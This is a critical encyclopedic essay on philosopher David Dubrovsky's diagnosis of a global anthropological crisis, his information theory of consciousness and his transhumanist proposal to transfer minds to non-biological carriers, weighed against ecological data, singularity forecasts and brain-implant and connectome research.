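# David Dubrovsky on the global anthropological crisis and its transhumanist solution

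## Who Dubrovsky is and what he argues

David Izrailevich Dubrovsky is a Russian philosopher who works on the relation between mind and brain at the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. In texts from 2012 onwards, he has also argued that modern consumer society is destroying the conditions of its own existence because of traits that humans inherit biologically, and that it can survive only if humans use technology to change themselves. He would prefer to transfer mind and personality to a non-biological body. His position is a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of their species. It rests on a theory of consciousness that he developed in the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

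### Career

Dubrovsky told Pirozhkova in *Philosophy and Karate-do* that he comes from Orekhov, a town in the Zaporizhzhia region of Ukraine, where his father was a barber. He turned 95 in March 2024, according to the *Voprosy filosofii* editors' introduction to *The Match Must Go On in Any Weather* (2024). *Philosophy as a Profession and a Way of Life* (Dubrovsky and Reznik, 2019) describes his early years. He had finished five grades of school when the war came, worked on a collective farm and then at a lathe, served at the front, and left the army in August 1945. He came to philosophy at Kyiv University almost by accident, because philology had four applicants for each place and philosophy only two. After his degree he taught logic and psychology at a school in Donetsk, then metalwork when the authorities dropped those subjects. In 1957 the city's medical institute hired him to teach philosophy.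 He moved to Moscow in 1970 as a professor at Moscow State University and an editor at the journal *Filosofskie nauki*.

His first major book, *Mental Phenomena and the Brain* (1971), presented his 1969 doctoral thesis. By then he was in a dispute that affected the rest of his Soviet career. In *Mind and Brain*, Dubrovsky (2024) recalls that in 1968 he publicly challenged Evald Ilyenkov, an influential Marxist philosopher who held that upbringing and society form the human mind and that biology contributes almost nothing. Ilyenkov's best-known evidence was the education of four deaf-blind students, who he said had no mental life until their teachers created one. Dubrovsky replies that the four lost their sight and hearing relatively late, after they had developed consciousness and language, and that two kept some vision and two some hearing. One of the students, Sergei Sirotkin, confirmed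 at a later conference that Ilyenkov had concealed such facts.

Because of the dispute, Dubrovsky had to defend his thesis three times before the dissertation council and a fourth time before the state commission that confirms degrees, and in 1980 the Communist Party's journal *Kommunist* accused him of revising the Marxist-Leninist theory of consciousness. Ilyenkov's followers still call Dubrovsky a "biologiser". The label reflects his belief that heredity determines much of what people want and do, and his later argument about civilisation depends on that belief.

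He later co-founded the Academy's council on the methodology of artificial intelligence and co-chaired it for 18 years. *To David Izrailevich Dubrovsky*, a birthday notice by Kh. E. Marinosyan (2024), lists him as editor-in-chief of *Filosofskie nauki* and deputy chairman of that council. He has written almost entirely in Russian, but in 2019 he set out his theory in the English-language journal *AIMS Neuroscience*. By his own count, the article drew about 500 responses, including 26 invitations to speak at conferences. Dubrovsky takes them as recognition, though invitations are weaker evidence of a theory's standing than published discussion of it.

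### The information approach to mind and brain

All this work stems from what English-speaking philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness. A pain or a thought has no mass, energy or position in space, so it is hard to see how it could belong to the workings of a brain, and harder still to see how it could make a hand move. Dubrovsky calls conscious experience, as lived by the person who has it, *subjective reality*. In *Cybernetic Immortality*, he adds that it stops for a time in dreamless sleep, a faint or a coma, and that it always belongs to a particular self with its own history.

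A. K. Marinosyan (2025), in *The Significance of D.I. Dubrovsky's Information Theory of Consciousness*, sets out the theory's three premises: information exists only in a physical carrier; the same information can exist in carriers with different physical properties; and an experience can count as information about its object, so that seeing an apple is having information about the apple. If all three hold, an experience relates to a brain process as a message relates to its medium. The two occur together and correspond one to one, and neither causes the other in the ordinary sense. Dubrovsky calls the link between them a code dependence, which gives neuroscience the task of deciphering the codes.

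Two general principles support the theory:

- *Invariance of information* means that physically different media can carry the same information, as when one message reaches a reader in ink and a listener in sound.
- *Isofunctionalism*, which he traces to the mathematician Alan Turing, means that physically different systems can reproduce the same set of functions, as an abacus and an electronic calculator both add.

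In *Communicative Approach to the Evaluation Criteria Analysis*, Dubrovsky (2023) uses an example to show how information can be a cause. One person asks another to pass a book, and the other passes it. The physical properties of the sound do not account for the result, since a listener who knew no Russian would not understand the same sounds, and the speaker could have made the request another way. The effect depends on the information and on a code that the listener has learned. Dubrovsky regards mental causation as a case of this "informational causality". On his account, a decision moves an arm as information, through the nerve processes that carry it. He grants that this account still needs thorough critical testing.

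Dubrovsky also has to explain why only some of the information in the brain is conscious. He attributes this to a subsystem of the brain that he calls the ego-system. In A. K. Marinosyan's summary, coding there takes two stages. The brain first forms information that remains "in the dark", and then forms information about that information. The person has a sensation or a thought to work with only after the second stage, and is not aware of the nerve cells involved. Dubrovsky supposes that this capacity arose in multicellular animals that moved about, because each had to control its body as a whole while its cells followed rigid programmes of their own.

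Dubrovsky argues that nothing in this structure requires living tissue. Under the two principles, a non-biological system could reproduce the functions of a brain, including mental functions. The system would have to organise its own information processes in the way that produces subjective reality, which he calls the main and most difficult point of the whole undertaking. In his view, copying would not be enough, since a complete record of the information in someone's brain, stored on a chip, would no more be a person than a book with the same contents.

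### Russia 2045

From 2012 Dubrovsky linked these ideas to Russia 2045, a public movement that Dmitry Itskov founded to pursue *cybernetic immortality*, the unlimited extension of a person's life by reproducing their mind and personality in a non-biological system. Itskov (2017), in *Sociocultural Aspects of Discussions about a Cybernetic Substratum*, describes the movement's main scientific project, "Avatar", as a plan to combine work in robotics, neuroscience and medicine. He places it in the tradition of Russian cosmism, which includes Nikolai Fedorov, who thought that a united humanity could overcome death, and the space-flight theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. Dubrovsky draws on the same tradition when he calls cybernetic immortality roughly the same kind of scientific problem as the one Tsiolkovsky posed by proposing that people could travel into space.

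The movement held its first international congress, "Global Future 2045", in Moscow on 17–20 February 2012, with about 1,000 participants. A Russian scientific conference of the same name followed in Belgorod in April 2013. The movement held its second international congress at Lincoln Center in New York in June 2013, where the speakers included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Raymond Kurzweil, the physicist Roger Penrose and the geneticist George Church. Dubrovsky (2013) gives these details in *Human Nature, Mass Consciousness and the Global Future*, an article based on the Belgorod conference, in which he writes as one of the movement's "active representatives". He also edited *Global Future 2045: Convergent Technologies (NBICS) and Transhumanist Evolution*, a volume published by the movement's Scientific Council.

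Dubrovsky claimed more than 25,000 supporters for the movement in 2013 and gave it a large role. He complained that political leaders and the United Nations were ignoring the crisis expected in the middle of the century, and argued that a voluntary organisation therefore had to start the work, gathering money, talent and, in time, state support. In *Biological Roots of the Anthropological Crisis*, he hoped this would lead to a powerful international body led by Russia.

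Itskov was still presenting the project as ongoing in late 2017, when he listed his affiliation as a non-profit organisation called MIR 2045. It is unclear whether the movement has been active since. Dubrovsky does not mention it in his 2023 paper or in the account of his career he published in 2024.

### The sequence of texts

Dubrovsky was interested in the subject before the movement began, since a 2007 collection of his essays has a chapter on human nature and social processes. He developed the full argument in two short articles in 2012. *Biological Roots of the Anthropological Crisis* refers to the Moscow congress as recent and ends by promising another article on whether the movement's aims are feasible, a question that *Cybernetic Immortality* addresses. The 2013 article restates the diagnosis and the remedy, and adds a long discussion of "mass consciousness", the outlook of the ordinary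 member of a consumer society.

Dubrovsky later turned to artificial intelligence. *The Task of the Creation of Artificial General Intelligence and the Problem of Consciousness* (2021) and *An Epistemological Analysis of the Social and Humanitarian Significance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2022) concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is general in scope, works without a human operator and teaches itself. In *The Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Global Crisis of Earthly Civilization* (2022), he connects AGI with the older diagnosis and warns that people could lose control of it.

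That last paper repeats the 2013 account of human nature, in places almost word for word, but leaves out cybernetic immortality and Russia 2045. Dubrovsky now argues that "monopolarity", the dominance of the United States and its Western allies, is the main factor deepening the crisis, and that there is no way out unless it ends. The 2023 paper, which contains the example of the book, is mostly about information and communication and mentions the crisis only in passing.

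His latest known texts, both from 2024, are an article on how the mind controls the body and behaviour and the retrospective of his career. Other writers have taken up his theory. Tanyushina (2024), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Information and Consciousness*, examines his interpretation of AGI. A. K. Marinosyan proposes two experimental designs for language models based on the ego-system. One would give a model a lasting inner context, which it would learn to improve through contact with its surroundings. The other would separate continuous internal computation from a layer that puts the results into words. Marinosyan does not expect either design to solve the hard problem.

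### The argument in five steps

1. **Civilisation is destroying its own basis.** People produce more in order to consume more, and consume more in order to produce more. Dubrovsky calls this a "paranoid circle" and supports the charge with ecological figures and with forecasts of a turning point around the middle of the century. Dubrovsky compares humanity to a tumour that feeds on an organism and dies with it. Humanity knows what it is doing and does not stop, and here he sees the *anthropological crisis*, a loss of real meaning in human life and activity.

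2. **The cause lies in human nature.** He blames three traits above all: insatiable consumption, aggression towards other people, and excessive egoistic self-will. Behind them stands what he calls the *fundamental asymmetry*. Humans direct nearly all their effort at knowing and changing the outer world and very little at knowing and changing themselves. Animals also direct their activity outwards, but their needs stay stable, whereas human needs grow without limit. Knowledge of the danger has little effect, because people push it out of mind much as each of them pushes away the thought of death.

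3. **Human nature is biological.** By human nature Dubrovsky means the stable mental and bodily traits that recur in all peoples, periods and social systems. From their recurrence he infers that biology determines them, and since biology changes slowly, he concludes that human nature has stayed the same throughout recorded history. He accepts the usual formula that human beings are "biosocial", provided that the biological part counts as fundamental. The same inheritance includes altruism, which he thinks nothing can eradicate but which is at present losing ground to egoism.

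4. **Social reform alone therefore fails.** Plans for a better society, the Soviet attempt at communism being the largest, have in his view always run up against human nature. He does not regard institutions as unimportant. Society cannot change unless human beings do, he writes, and the reverse is also true, so that body, consciousness and social environment would have to evolve together.

5. **Humans must therefore change themselves, preferably by leaving the biological body.** Dubrovsky sees only two conceivable routes. One is to rewrite the human genome and so alter people's minds and needs. The other is to embody mind and personality in a non-biological system that organises itself. He gives seven reasons for preferring the non-biological route, among them that its results would be easier to control.

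The means would come from *NBICS convergence*, the joint development of nanotechnology, biotechnology, and information, cognitive and social technologies. Dubrovsky wants the social sciences and humanities to have the leading role, with the power to sanction innovations and the duty to foresee their dangers. He calls this process *anthropotechnological evolution*, a new stage in which technology changes human bodies, minds and society. It would be gradual, starting with systems that combine biological and non-biological parts.

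Dubrovsky calls the expected outcome *neo-humanity*. Its members would keep today's highest values, such as goodness, truth, justice, love and freedom, and develop them further once biological needs no longer shaped them. He contrasts this with "post-humanity", a machine civilisation with a hyper-rational consciousness and no remaining tie to human values. He doubts this forecast. He also expects neo-humanity to have a planetary consciousness alongside individual ones, and purposes that people with biological bodies can hardly imagine.

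## Evidence from history, ecology and forecasts for a crisis of human nature

### Ancient authors and the Soviet experiment

Dubrovsky's diagnosis depends on the claim that human beings have not changed in recorded history, and he supports this claim mainly with ancient literature. His favourite example is the *Characters* of Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle who sketched some thirty types of people, among them the flatterer and the miser. Dubrovsky writes that readers still meet the same types and behaviour about 2,300 years later. He also points to surviving evidence of daily life in Egypt and Mesopotamia, and to a letter in which the Roman official Pliny the Younger complains that a passion for gain has seized people, so that their property seems to own them.

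These texts show that greed and flattery are old, but they give little evidence about whether these traits have always been equally strong or common. Theophrastus picked faults his readers would recognise, and modern readers remember the sketches that fit people they know. Pliny's complaint that a passion "has seized" people suggests he thought his own time worse than others.

Researchers have tried to measure how aggression, one of Dubrovsky's three harmful traits, has changed over time. Nazaretyan (2013), in *The Middle of the 21st Century*, uses a "bloodshed ratio", the number of killings in a given period divided by the population. He reports that the ratio fell over thousands of years, even as weapons became deadlier and people lived closer together. Estimates for early societies are rough, but he finds the same trend in his own group's calculations and in foreign research. He attributes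 the decline to culture, arguing that societies with more powerful technology need stronger norms of restraint and that those that fail to develop them destroy themselves.

If Nazaretyan is right, people have become less deadly to one another without any change in their genes. Dubrovsky could reply that the disposition to violence remains and only its expression varies, since he accepts that physical and social conditions modify inherited traits. But a civilisation's survival depends on how people behave, so if he is right about this, social reform has more scope than his argument allows.

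Dubrovsky's main modern example is the Soviet Union. He argues that communism revealed a "shortage" of altruism in ordinary people, and that neither force nor "communist upbringing" could produce the promised new man. The failure is evidence against the belief that upbringing can shape people almost without limit. But a planned economy can also fail because planners lack information, or because workers gain nothing from working well. A single experiment that relied heavily on compulsion is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

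### From "found in every age" to "biologically fixed"

In his 2022 paper, Dubrovsky says that the recurrence of these traits in all periods and peoples points "unambiguously" to biology, but a practice can also be universal because people everywhere face similar problems. Every known society cooks food, for example, though children have to learn how. And a trait with a genetic basis isn't necessarily fixed. Height is strongly heritable, yet average height rose by several centimetres in many countries during the 20th century as diet and health improved.

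Dubrovsky further argues that because biological change is slow, human nature has not changed. This is circular, since his evidence that human nature is biological was that it had not changed.

### The asymmetry and its animal origin

Dubrovsky uses the fundamental asymmetry to explain why an ancient inheritance has become dangerous. Other animals are also directed outward, but he argued in 2012 that they sense and regulate their own bodies well enough for the lives they lead, and that their small effect on their surroundings helps to maintain the ecosystem. He says that in humans "certain genetic innovations" upset this arrangement, but he does not identify them, so the biological part of his explanation remains a conjecture.

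His picture of animal life is also too harmonious. In Nazaretyan's account, the great crises of the pre-human biosphere happened mostly because living things changed their environment until their established ways of life no longer worked in it.

The asymmetry may not be universal among humans either. Stepin (2011) argues in *Globalisation and the Dialogue of Cultures* that Western culture typically directs effort outward, while traditional Eastern cultures directed it more towards self-education, self-restraint and fitting into a tradition. The contrast is very broad, and Dubrovsky could answer that Chinese and Indian peasants also spent most of their working lives changing the outer world. Still, if cultures differ even moderately, genes cannot fully explain the asymmetry.

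Dubrovsky extends his tumour comparison by likening the spread of human society across regions to the spread of cancer cells to other organs. The comparison describes fast growth at the expense of a host, but it is not evidence about the cause. It also fails in an important way, because people, unlike tumour cells, can decide to reproduce less, and in most of the world they now have fewer children than their grandparents did.

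Dubrovsky's claim that altruism is also innate relies on the Soviet geneticist Vladimir Efroimson, who argued that altruism helped higher animals survive. Baboons, for instance, protect one another and sacrifice themselves when a leopard attacks the troop. On this view, early human groups survived because their members were unusually willing to help each other.

The biological diagnosis has trouble explaining why egoism is now growing rapidly, as Dubrovsky says it is, above all in the behaviour of institutions. Genes do not change that fast, so the growth must have social causes. Dubrovsky himself connects it with the deepening crisis of consumer society, so by his own account the crisis strengthens the egoism that is supposed to produce it.

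### What the ecological figures measure

Dubrovsky gave two figures in 2012 to show the scale of the damage. The first was that the Earth had 35% fewer living beings than in 1970. He named no source. The base year suggests he was using the Living Planet Index, published by WWF and the Zoological Society of London, in which case he misread it.

The index covers monitored populations of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, but not plants or invertebrates. Researchers calculate how fast each population has grown or shrunk, weight the results and take a geometric mean. Ignoring the weights, if one population fell from 100 to 10 and another rose from 10,000 to 10,100, the index would show an average decline of 68%, even though the total number of animals would have risen by ten. WWF (2024) warned that the index does not give the number of animals or populations lost.

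The latest value is an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022, across 35,803 populations. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that 50% of these populations were shrinking, 43% were growing and 7% were stable. The average decline is so large because some populations shrank very steeply. Ritchie explains that each edition recalculates the whole series from a changed set of populations, which accounts for almost all of the move from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in 2024, so comparing editions does not show that losses have doubled since Dubrovsky wrote. The losses are serious, but they vary a great deal from place to place, which fits badly with a single cause at work everywhere.

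Dubrovsky's second figure was that humanity uses in nine months what the Earth produces in a year. Twelve divided by nine is 1.33, so people would need about one and a third Earths to live within their means. The figure corresponds to Earth Overshoot Day, for which Global Footprint Network's *About Earth Overshoot Day* gives the formula:

date = (biocapacity ÷ ecological footprint) × 365

Biocapacity is what ecosystems can regenerate in a year, and the ecological footprint is what people demand from them. In 2026 Earth Overshoot Day fell on 30 July, the 211th day of the year. Dividing 365 by 211 gives 1.73 Earths, the value that Global Footprint Network (2026) announced.

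Dubrovsky inaccurately added that the resources include water and air. The measure covers things such as food, fibre, timber and the absorption of carbon, according to the United Nations University (2025). It does not count the water people drink or the air they breathe.

The measure is also sensitive to revisions. The 2026 date came six days later than the 2025 date. According to Global Footprint Network's *How the Date of Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Was Calculated* (2026), new data, mainly a higher estimate of how much carbon the oceans absorb, moved the date eight days later, while real deterioration moved it two days earlier. The rise from Dubrovsky's 1.33 to 1.73 therefore mixes real growth with changes in method.

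The largest component of the footprint is the area that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and this component is a common target of objections. A switch to cleaner energy could therefore remove much of the overshoot even if people wanted as many goods as before. The figure supports Dubrovsky's claim that humanity is living beyond its means, but it is not evidence that only a change in human nature can help.

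### The mid-century forecasts

Dubrovsky writes that "numerous studies" and mathematical models place a "singular" threshold around mid-century. He sees only two possibilities beyond it, the ruin of humanity or a new stage of social organisation. He cites Nazaretyan and the philosopher of science Vyacheslav Stepin.

The models that Nazaretyan describes start from a list of turning points, from the first life on Earth through the great changes in the biosphere to the revolutions of human history. The intervals between them shrink in a regular way over about four billion years. Suppose that one interval lasts T years and that each later one is shorter by the same factor a. The total time still to come is then

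T + T/a + T/a² + … = T × a/(a − 1)

With T = 100 and a = 2, infinitely many turning points would fit into 200 years. The singularity is the date when the intervals reach zero, which is around 2050 for the series Nazaretyan uses.

No real process can change infinitely fast, so the result means at most that the old pattern must end by about then. Nazaretyan treats the singularity as a puzzle to interpret and sees three ways the pattern could end, while Dubrovsky sees two. The biosphere and society could decay, civilisation could break through to a cosmic stage, or development could stall at its present peak. Nazaretyan (2018) suggests in *The Polyfurcation Century* that a stall could come from people moving their main activities into virtual reality. It might last a long time, but he expects decay to follow eventually.

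The date of the singularity depends heavily on which events are chosen. Korotayev (2018), in *Horizons of the 21st Century*, analysed Raymond Kurzweil's list, which runs from the origin of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. A very simple function fits the list almost perfectly, but its singularity falls near 2029. Recent events are also better documented than remote ones, so any such list tends to be denser towards the present, whatever the true pace of change.

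In a famous 1960 forecast, the physicist Heinz von Foerster extended the curve of world population growth and found that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Malkov (2025), in *Russia as a Civilisation-State*, recalls this date as an example of the singularity problem. The curve had fitted the past well, but growth slowed within decades, and the day passed with a little over eight billion people on Earth. Budanov (2023), in *Metaphysics, Ontologies and Scenarios*, says that humanity is already overcoming the demographic singularity through this slowdown. He still expects a wider singularity in the middle of the century, but concludes that nobody can build predictive models of what follows it, because it would overturn laws of development that have held for thousands of years.

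Nazaretyan himself warned in 2018 that extending current trends in a straight line had been the main source of error in social forecasting, and that models which look non-linear can fail in a similar way. His remedy is to use the longest possible record and many disciplines, but forecasters with a longer record must still choose which events to include.

In his later work *The 21st Century as a Radical Transformation of the Type of Civilisational Development*, Stepin (2017) attributes the mid-century date to "many futurologists" and adds no independent calculation. In his general account of how complex systems change, a system enters a period of chaos in which several scenarios compete until one becomes dominant and then irreversible. He thinks the present transition could take several decades. His account gives a reason to expect instability, but no grounds for a particular date.

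### Explaining a recent rise

According to Global Footprint Network's *Past Earth Overshoot Days*, humanity's demand on nature first exceeded the yearly supply in 1973. A constant human appetite for consumption cannot by itself explain that change. Dubrovsky's best answer would be that the appetite was always there and that modern industry gave people the means to satisfy it. This is plausible, but he would still have to show that the appetite has no limit.

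Differences between countries make it harder to attribute overconsumption to human nature. Statista's *The Countries With No Earth Overshoot Day* (2024) reports that humanity would need five Earths if everyone lived like people in the United States, and between 3 and 3.3 if everyone lived like people in Germany or France. All three countries are rich, and their people share the same biology. Higher American incomes may explain part of the gap. Differences in how people heat their homes, travel and generate power also explain part of it, and governments can influence these.

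Stepin offers a cause that did change. His 2011 article dates consumer society to the second half of the 20th century, when Western economies came to depend on constantly rising consumption. His later paper describes how firms sustain demand by advertising replacements for things that still work and by making goods that wear out quickly. This is the same "paranoid circle", but as a feature of an economic system. If people's wants naturally grew without limit, firms would have less reason to spend so much on stimulating them.

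Stepin traces this system to a set of values that took shape in Europe between the Renaissance and the Enlightenment, including the view of nature as a store of resources for human use. He finds the same values at the root of Marxism, so his account can also cover Soviet industry. It explains the timing of the crisis better than an unchanging human nature does, and Dubrovsky cites Stepin in support of his own position.

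Loskutov (2025) offers a more radical alternative in *Transhumanism versus Humanism*, blaming capitalist culture and what Marxists call commodity fetishism. He argues that people who sell their abilities on a market begin to see themselves as things, and can then accept the idea of replacing a human being with a better product. On this view, Dubrovsky's remedy is a symptom of consumer society.

Loskutov criticizes transhumanism in general and cites Dubrovsky only once, on immortality. The crisis that concerns him is the harm that social development does to human biology, and he offers no data on consumption or ecological damage. As a theory of greed, his account would also have to explain the greed that Pliny complained about long before modern capitalism. It is useful here because it shows that the traits Dubrovsky calls natural could be partly produced by the society in which he observes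 them.

### The unipolar order

In 2022, Dubrovsky named "monopolarity", or Western dominance, as the main factor in the crisis, basing the charge largely on consumption. He argues that the "golden billion", a Russian term for the population of the rich countries, consumes far more than everyone else and imposes its values and interests on the world. In his account, it needs other countries' resources to keep producing more, and therefore needs political power over them. It also needs them to buy its goods. Dubrovsky warns that the resulting conflicts could lead to a third world war. His paper appeared in the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it does not discuss the invasion or Russia's own part in international conflict.

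Others share parts of this view. Stepin names American political and military dominance among the forces behind the present form of globalisation, and thinks a multipolar world would leave more room for new values. Nikiforov (2021), in *What Future Awaits Humanity?*, calls the forecasts of doom by the Club of Rome, Francis Fukuyama and the transhumanists Eurocentric. The national footprints show that consumption is very unequal, but this does not show that American dominance caused the overshoot. Overshoot began in 1973, when the Soviet Union was still a rival superpower.

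Dubrovsky links the political thesis to the biological one by arguing that the unipolar order exploits negative traits common to all people. The two theses are compatible if human nature is the permanent condition and the political order worsens its effects. But then the political order explains why the crisis is deepening now, and social change matters much more than it did in his texts of 2012 and 2013. He partly accepts this when he calls the end of monopolarity a necessary condition for a humane stage of anthropotechnological evolution.

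Dubrovsky does not explain why the end of American dominance would reduce consumption when people in the new centres of power have the same human nature. The same paper says that hundreds of millions of people, whatever their nationality, religion or income, willingly use technology to consume more, and that humanity itself is responsible. Stepin observed in 2011 that most fast-developing countries want to raise consumption per person, ideally to Western levels.

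## Evidence from theory and the laboratory that a mind could leave its biological body

### Rewriting the genome or leaving the body

Dubrovsky sees two possible ways out of the crisis, rewriting the genome or moving the mind to a non-biological system. He considers rewriting the genome slower, more complicated and more dangerous. He warns that it could start an uncontrolled chain of mutations and produce creatures that leave humans no place on Earth.

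He gave seven reasons for preferring the non-biological route in 2012, and Dubrovsky repeated them with small changes in 2013:

1. It avoids radical interference in the genome and relies on digital models, whose results are easier to control.
2. It can build on well-developed theory in computing, cybernetics and robotics.
3. It follows the main direction of NBICS convergence.
4. It could extend life radically, up to cybernetic immortality, and give people meanings and values that a biologically limited mind cannot reach.
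5. It could replace the consumption of matter and energy with the consumption of information, and so stop the destruction of the environment.
6. It allows people to go on studying and protecting living nature, which he thinks could last many thousands of years once they stopped damaging it.
7. It would preserve human reason even if a war, a cosmic event or a change in the Earth itself destroyed biological life.

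Some of these reasons do not favour either route. Genetic engineering is part of NBICS convergence, and editing genes would not stop anyone from protecting nature. On control, Dubrovsky compares a genetic disaster with a digital success, although software spreads faster than any gene and he later warned about losing control of AGI. He is more convincing when he calls the genetic route complicated, because traits such as greed depend on many genes as well as on circumstances, and nobody knows which genes to change. A mind in a machine could survive without air and food, but it would need electricity, spare parts and the factories that make them, all of which a war could destroy.

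The claim about consumption matters most, because without it the remedy would do nothing for the ecological crisis. People without biological bodies would need no farmland, which would greatly reduce their use of land. But in Dubrovsky's own theory, information exists only in a physical carrier, so using it always takes some matter and energy. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. Material consumption has not fallen as data centres have grown.

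Running a mind on a computer might also take far more energy than a brain uses. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer to simulate a very simplified network with as many neurons as a human brain. Supercomputers of that class typically draw tens of megawatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Better hardware may close much of this gap, but with today's hardware a digital population would add to the demand for energy.

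### From two principles to a conscious machine

Dubrovsky begins his case for feasibility by inferring from isofunctionalism and the invariance of information that a machine could reproduce mental functions. An abacus and a calculator can both add, because addition is just a relation between input numbers and their sum. Whether pain is also just a relation between inputs and outputs is one of the main disputes in the philosophy of mind. Dolinina objects in *Who Will Be Resurrected in the Cybernetic Avatar?* that people who appeal to isofunctionalism don't discuss the nature of consciousness.

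The objection applies to the principle, but it applies less well to Dubrovsky's own view, because he does not think that just any copy of a brain's contents would be conscious. He explains why in his criticism of A. Bolonkin, a professor who told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1998 that people would achieve immortality by 2020. Bolonkin expected supercomputers to overtake the brain, after which engineers would copy all the information in a person's neurons onto a chip. He believed the resulting "electronic man" could take on any body and travel through space at the speed of light.

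Dubrovsky replies that nobody knows how to read out all this information, or even what "all" would mean, because the brain organises information on many levels. He adds that even if engineers managed to read it all out, they would have only a record, like the book in his comparison.

Bolonkin could answer that a chip, unlike a book, can run the information it stores. That leaves open what the running system must have in common with the brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Dubrovsky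 wants an emulation that also reproduces the causes of subjective reality. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their report.

Dubrovsky says engineers would have to reproduce the ego-system, the brain subsystem responsible for a person's self. It has a genetic level and a biographical one, and it joins conscious and unconscious processes in a loop. Signals from the centres for sensation, motivation and memory circulate and combine to produce a conscious sensation. He concludes that the ego-system controls some of its own brain processes, because people can direct their own thoughts and every thought has a carrier in the brain. He therefore calls the ego-system self-organising, and sees this as a possible explanation of free will. Engineers would need to understand this structure and then find or invent a material that could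 support a similar one.

He also allows for a second method that does not depend on brain research. Researchers could analyse consciousness, thinking and complex activity as people experience them and build models of these, as work on artificial intelligence and artificial life already tries to do. The resulting structure might be simpler than a brain, because a machine could be reliable without the enormous redundancy that evolution uses. He notes that fish lay millions of eggs so that a few survive, and that a brain can lose millions of neurons in a stroke and recover much of its function.

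AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation since 2012, but modelling thinking in general could only create new minds. Such a model contains nobody's memories, so engineers would still have to extract a particular person's history from a brain to continue that person's life. The method could therefore produce Dubrovsky's neo-humanity without giving anyone now alive cybernetic immortality.

### What brain implants can do

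As evidence of progress, Dubrovsky listed the sequencing of the human genome, Craig Venter's "first artificial organism", a French artificial heart already in mass production, and a brain chip that let a paralysed person steer a cursor and a wheelchair. He overstated two of these. Venter's team had synthesised only a bacterium's genome, which they put into an existing cell, and surgeons first implanted the French heart in a patient in December 2013, more than a year after he wrote. Because a heart is a pump, replacing one is little evidence of whether anything could replace a brain.

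Brain implants are more relevant, and they have improved greatly. In a typical speech implant, electrodes in the cortex record signals from nerve cells while a paralysed person tries to speak, and software turns them into speech sounds and then into words. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, reports that in 2021 one participant could produce about 15 words a minute, about a quarter of them wrong, from a vocabulary of 50.

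Card and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a man with the motor neuron disease ALS who used his implant at home for nearly two years with no researcher present. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the system identified more than 99% of them correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000. He used the system for 3,800 hours, but that includes idle time. At his average speed, the words would take about 580 hours.

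Results still vary widely between patients. For one participant with complete paralysis and long-standing loss of speech, *Brain-to-Language Decoding* reports an error rate of 22% even with 50 words. Neuralink's implant is still experimental. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators approved a late-stage trial of it in November 2026, after tests with more than 30 people.

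These results support one part of Dubrovsky's theory. Researchers can decipher the code that links some brain activity to what a person is trying to say, reliably enough for daily life. But the implants read an output of the mind, and even two million words of that output leave out most of what made the speaker choose them.

### Copying a brain

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity, map its wiring and build a working model from the results. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of the brain in a larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*, and the recordings are usually too slow to catch single nerve impulses. In mice, researchers can record around a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain.

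Mapping has gone further, because researchers work on dead tissue and can take as long as they need. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and use AI to trace the neurons through images of the slices. Complete neural maps exist for the worm and the adult fruit fly. For humans, the largest sample with visible synapses is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

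The cost of tracing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first map of a worm's neurons to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that price, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used a map of one fruit fly's wiring to build a network of 172,433 simulated neurons, which they connected to a simulated body without training the network. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into sensory signals, and another turned nerve signals into leg movements. In nine arenas with obstacles, the simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons were connected, but kept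 the number and type of connections, it reached 18%. When they replayed its leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%.

This is probably the best laboratory evidence for Dubrovsky's principles, because a behaviour moved to a new medium along with the wiring that produces it. The experiment also showed that the map has gaps. Only seven of 15 well-known nerve pathways met the criteria the researchers had set in advance. One escape pathway failed until they added an electrical connection by hand. A smell activated 68% of the cells in the simulated fly's learning centre, compared with 5–10% in a living fly, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. The experiment measures behaviour, so it cannot show whether the simulated fly feels anything.

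The human-scale model by Feng and colleagues has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but brain scans determine only how strongly small regions connect to one another. The program generates the individual synapses from random numbers, and they never change, so the model cannot learn. Computers have reached roughly the size Bolonkin was waiting for, but Dubrovsky was right that size alone would not produce a person.

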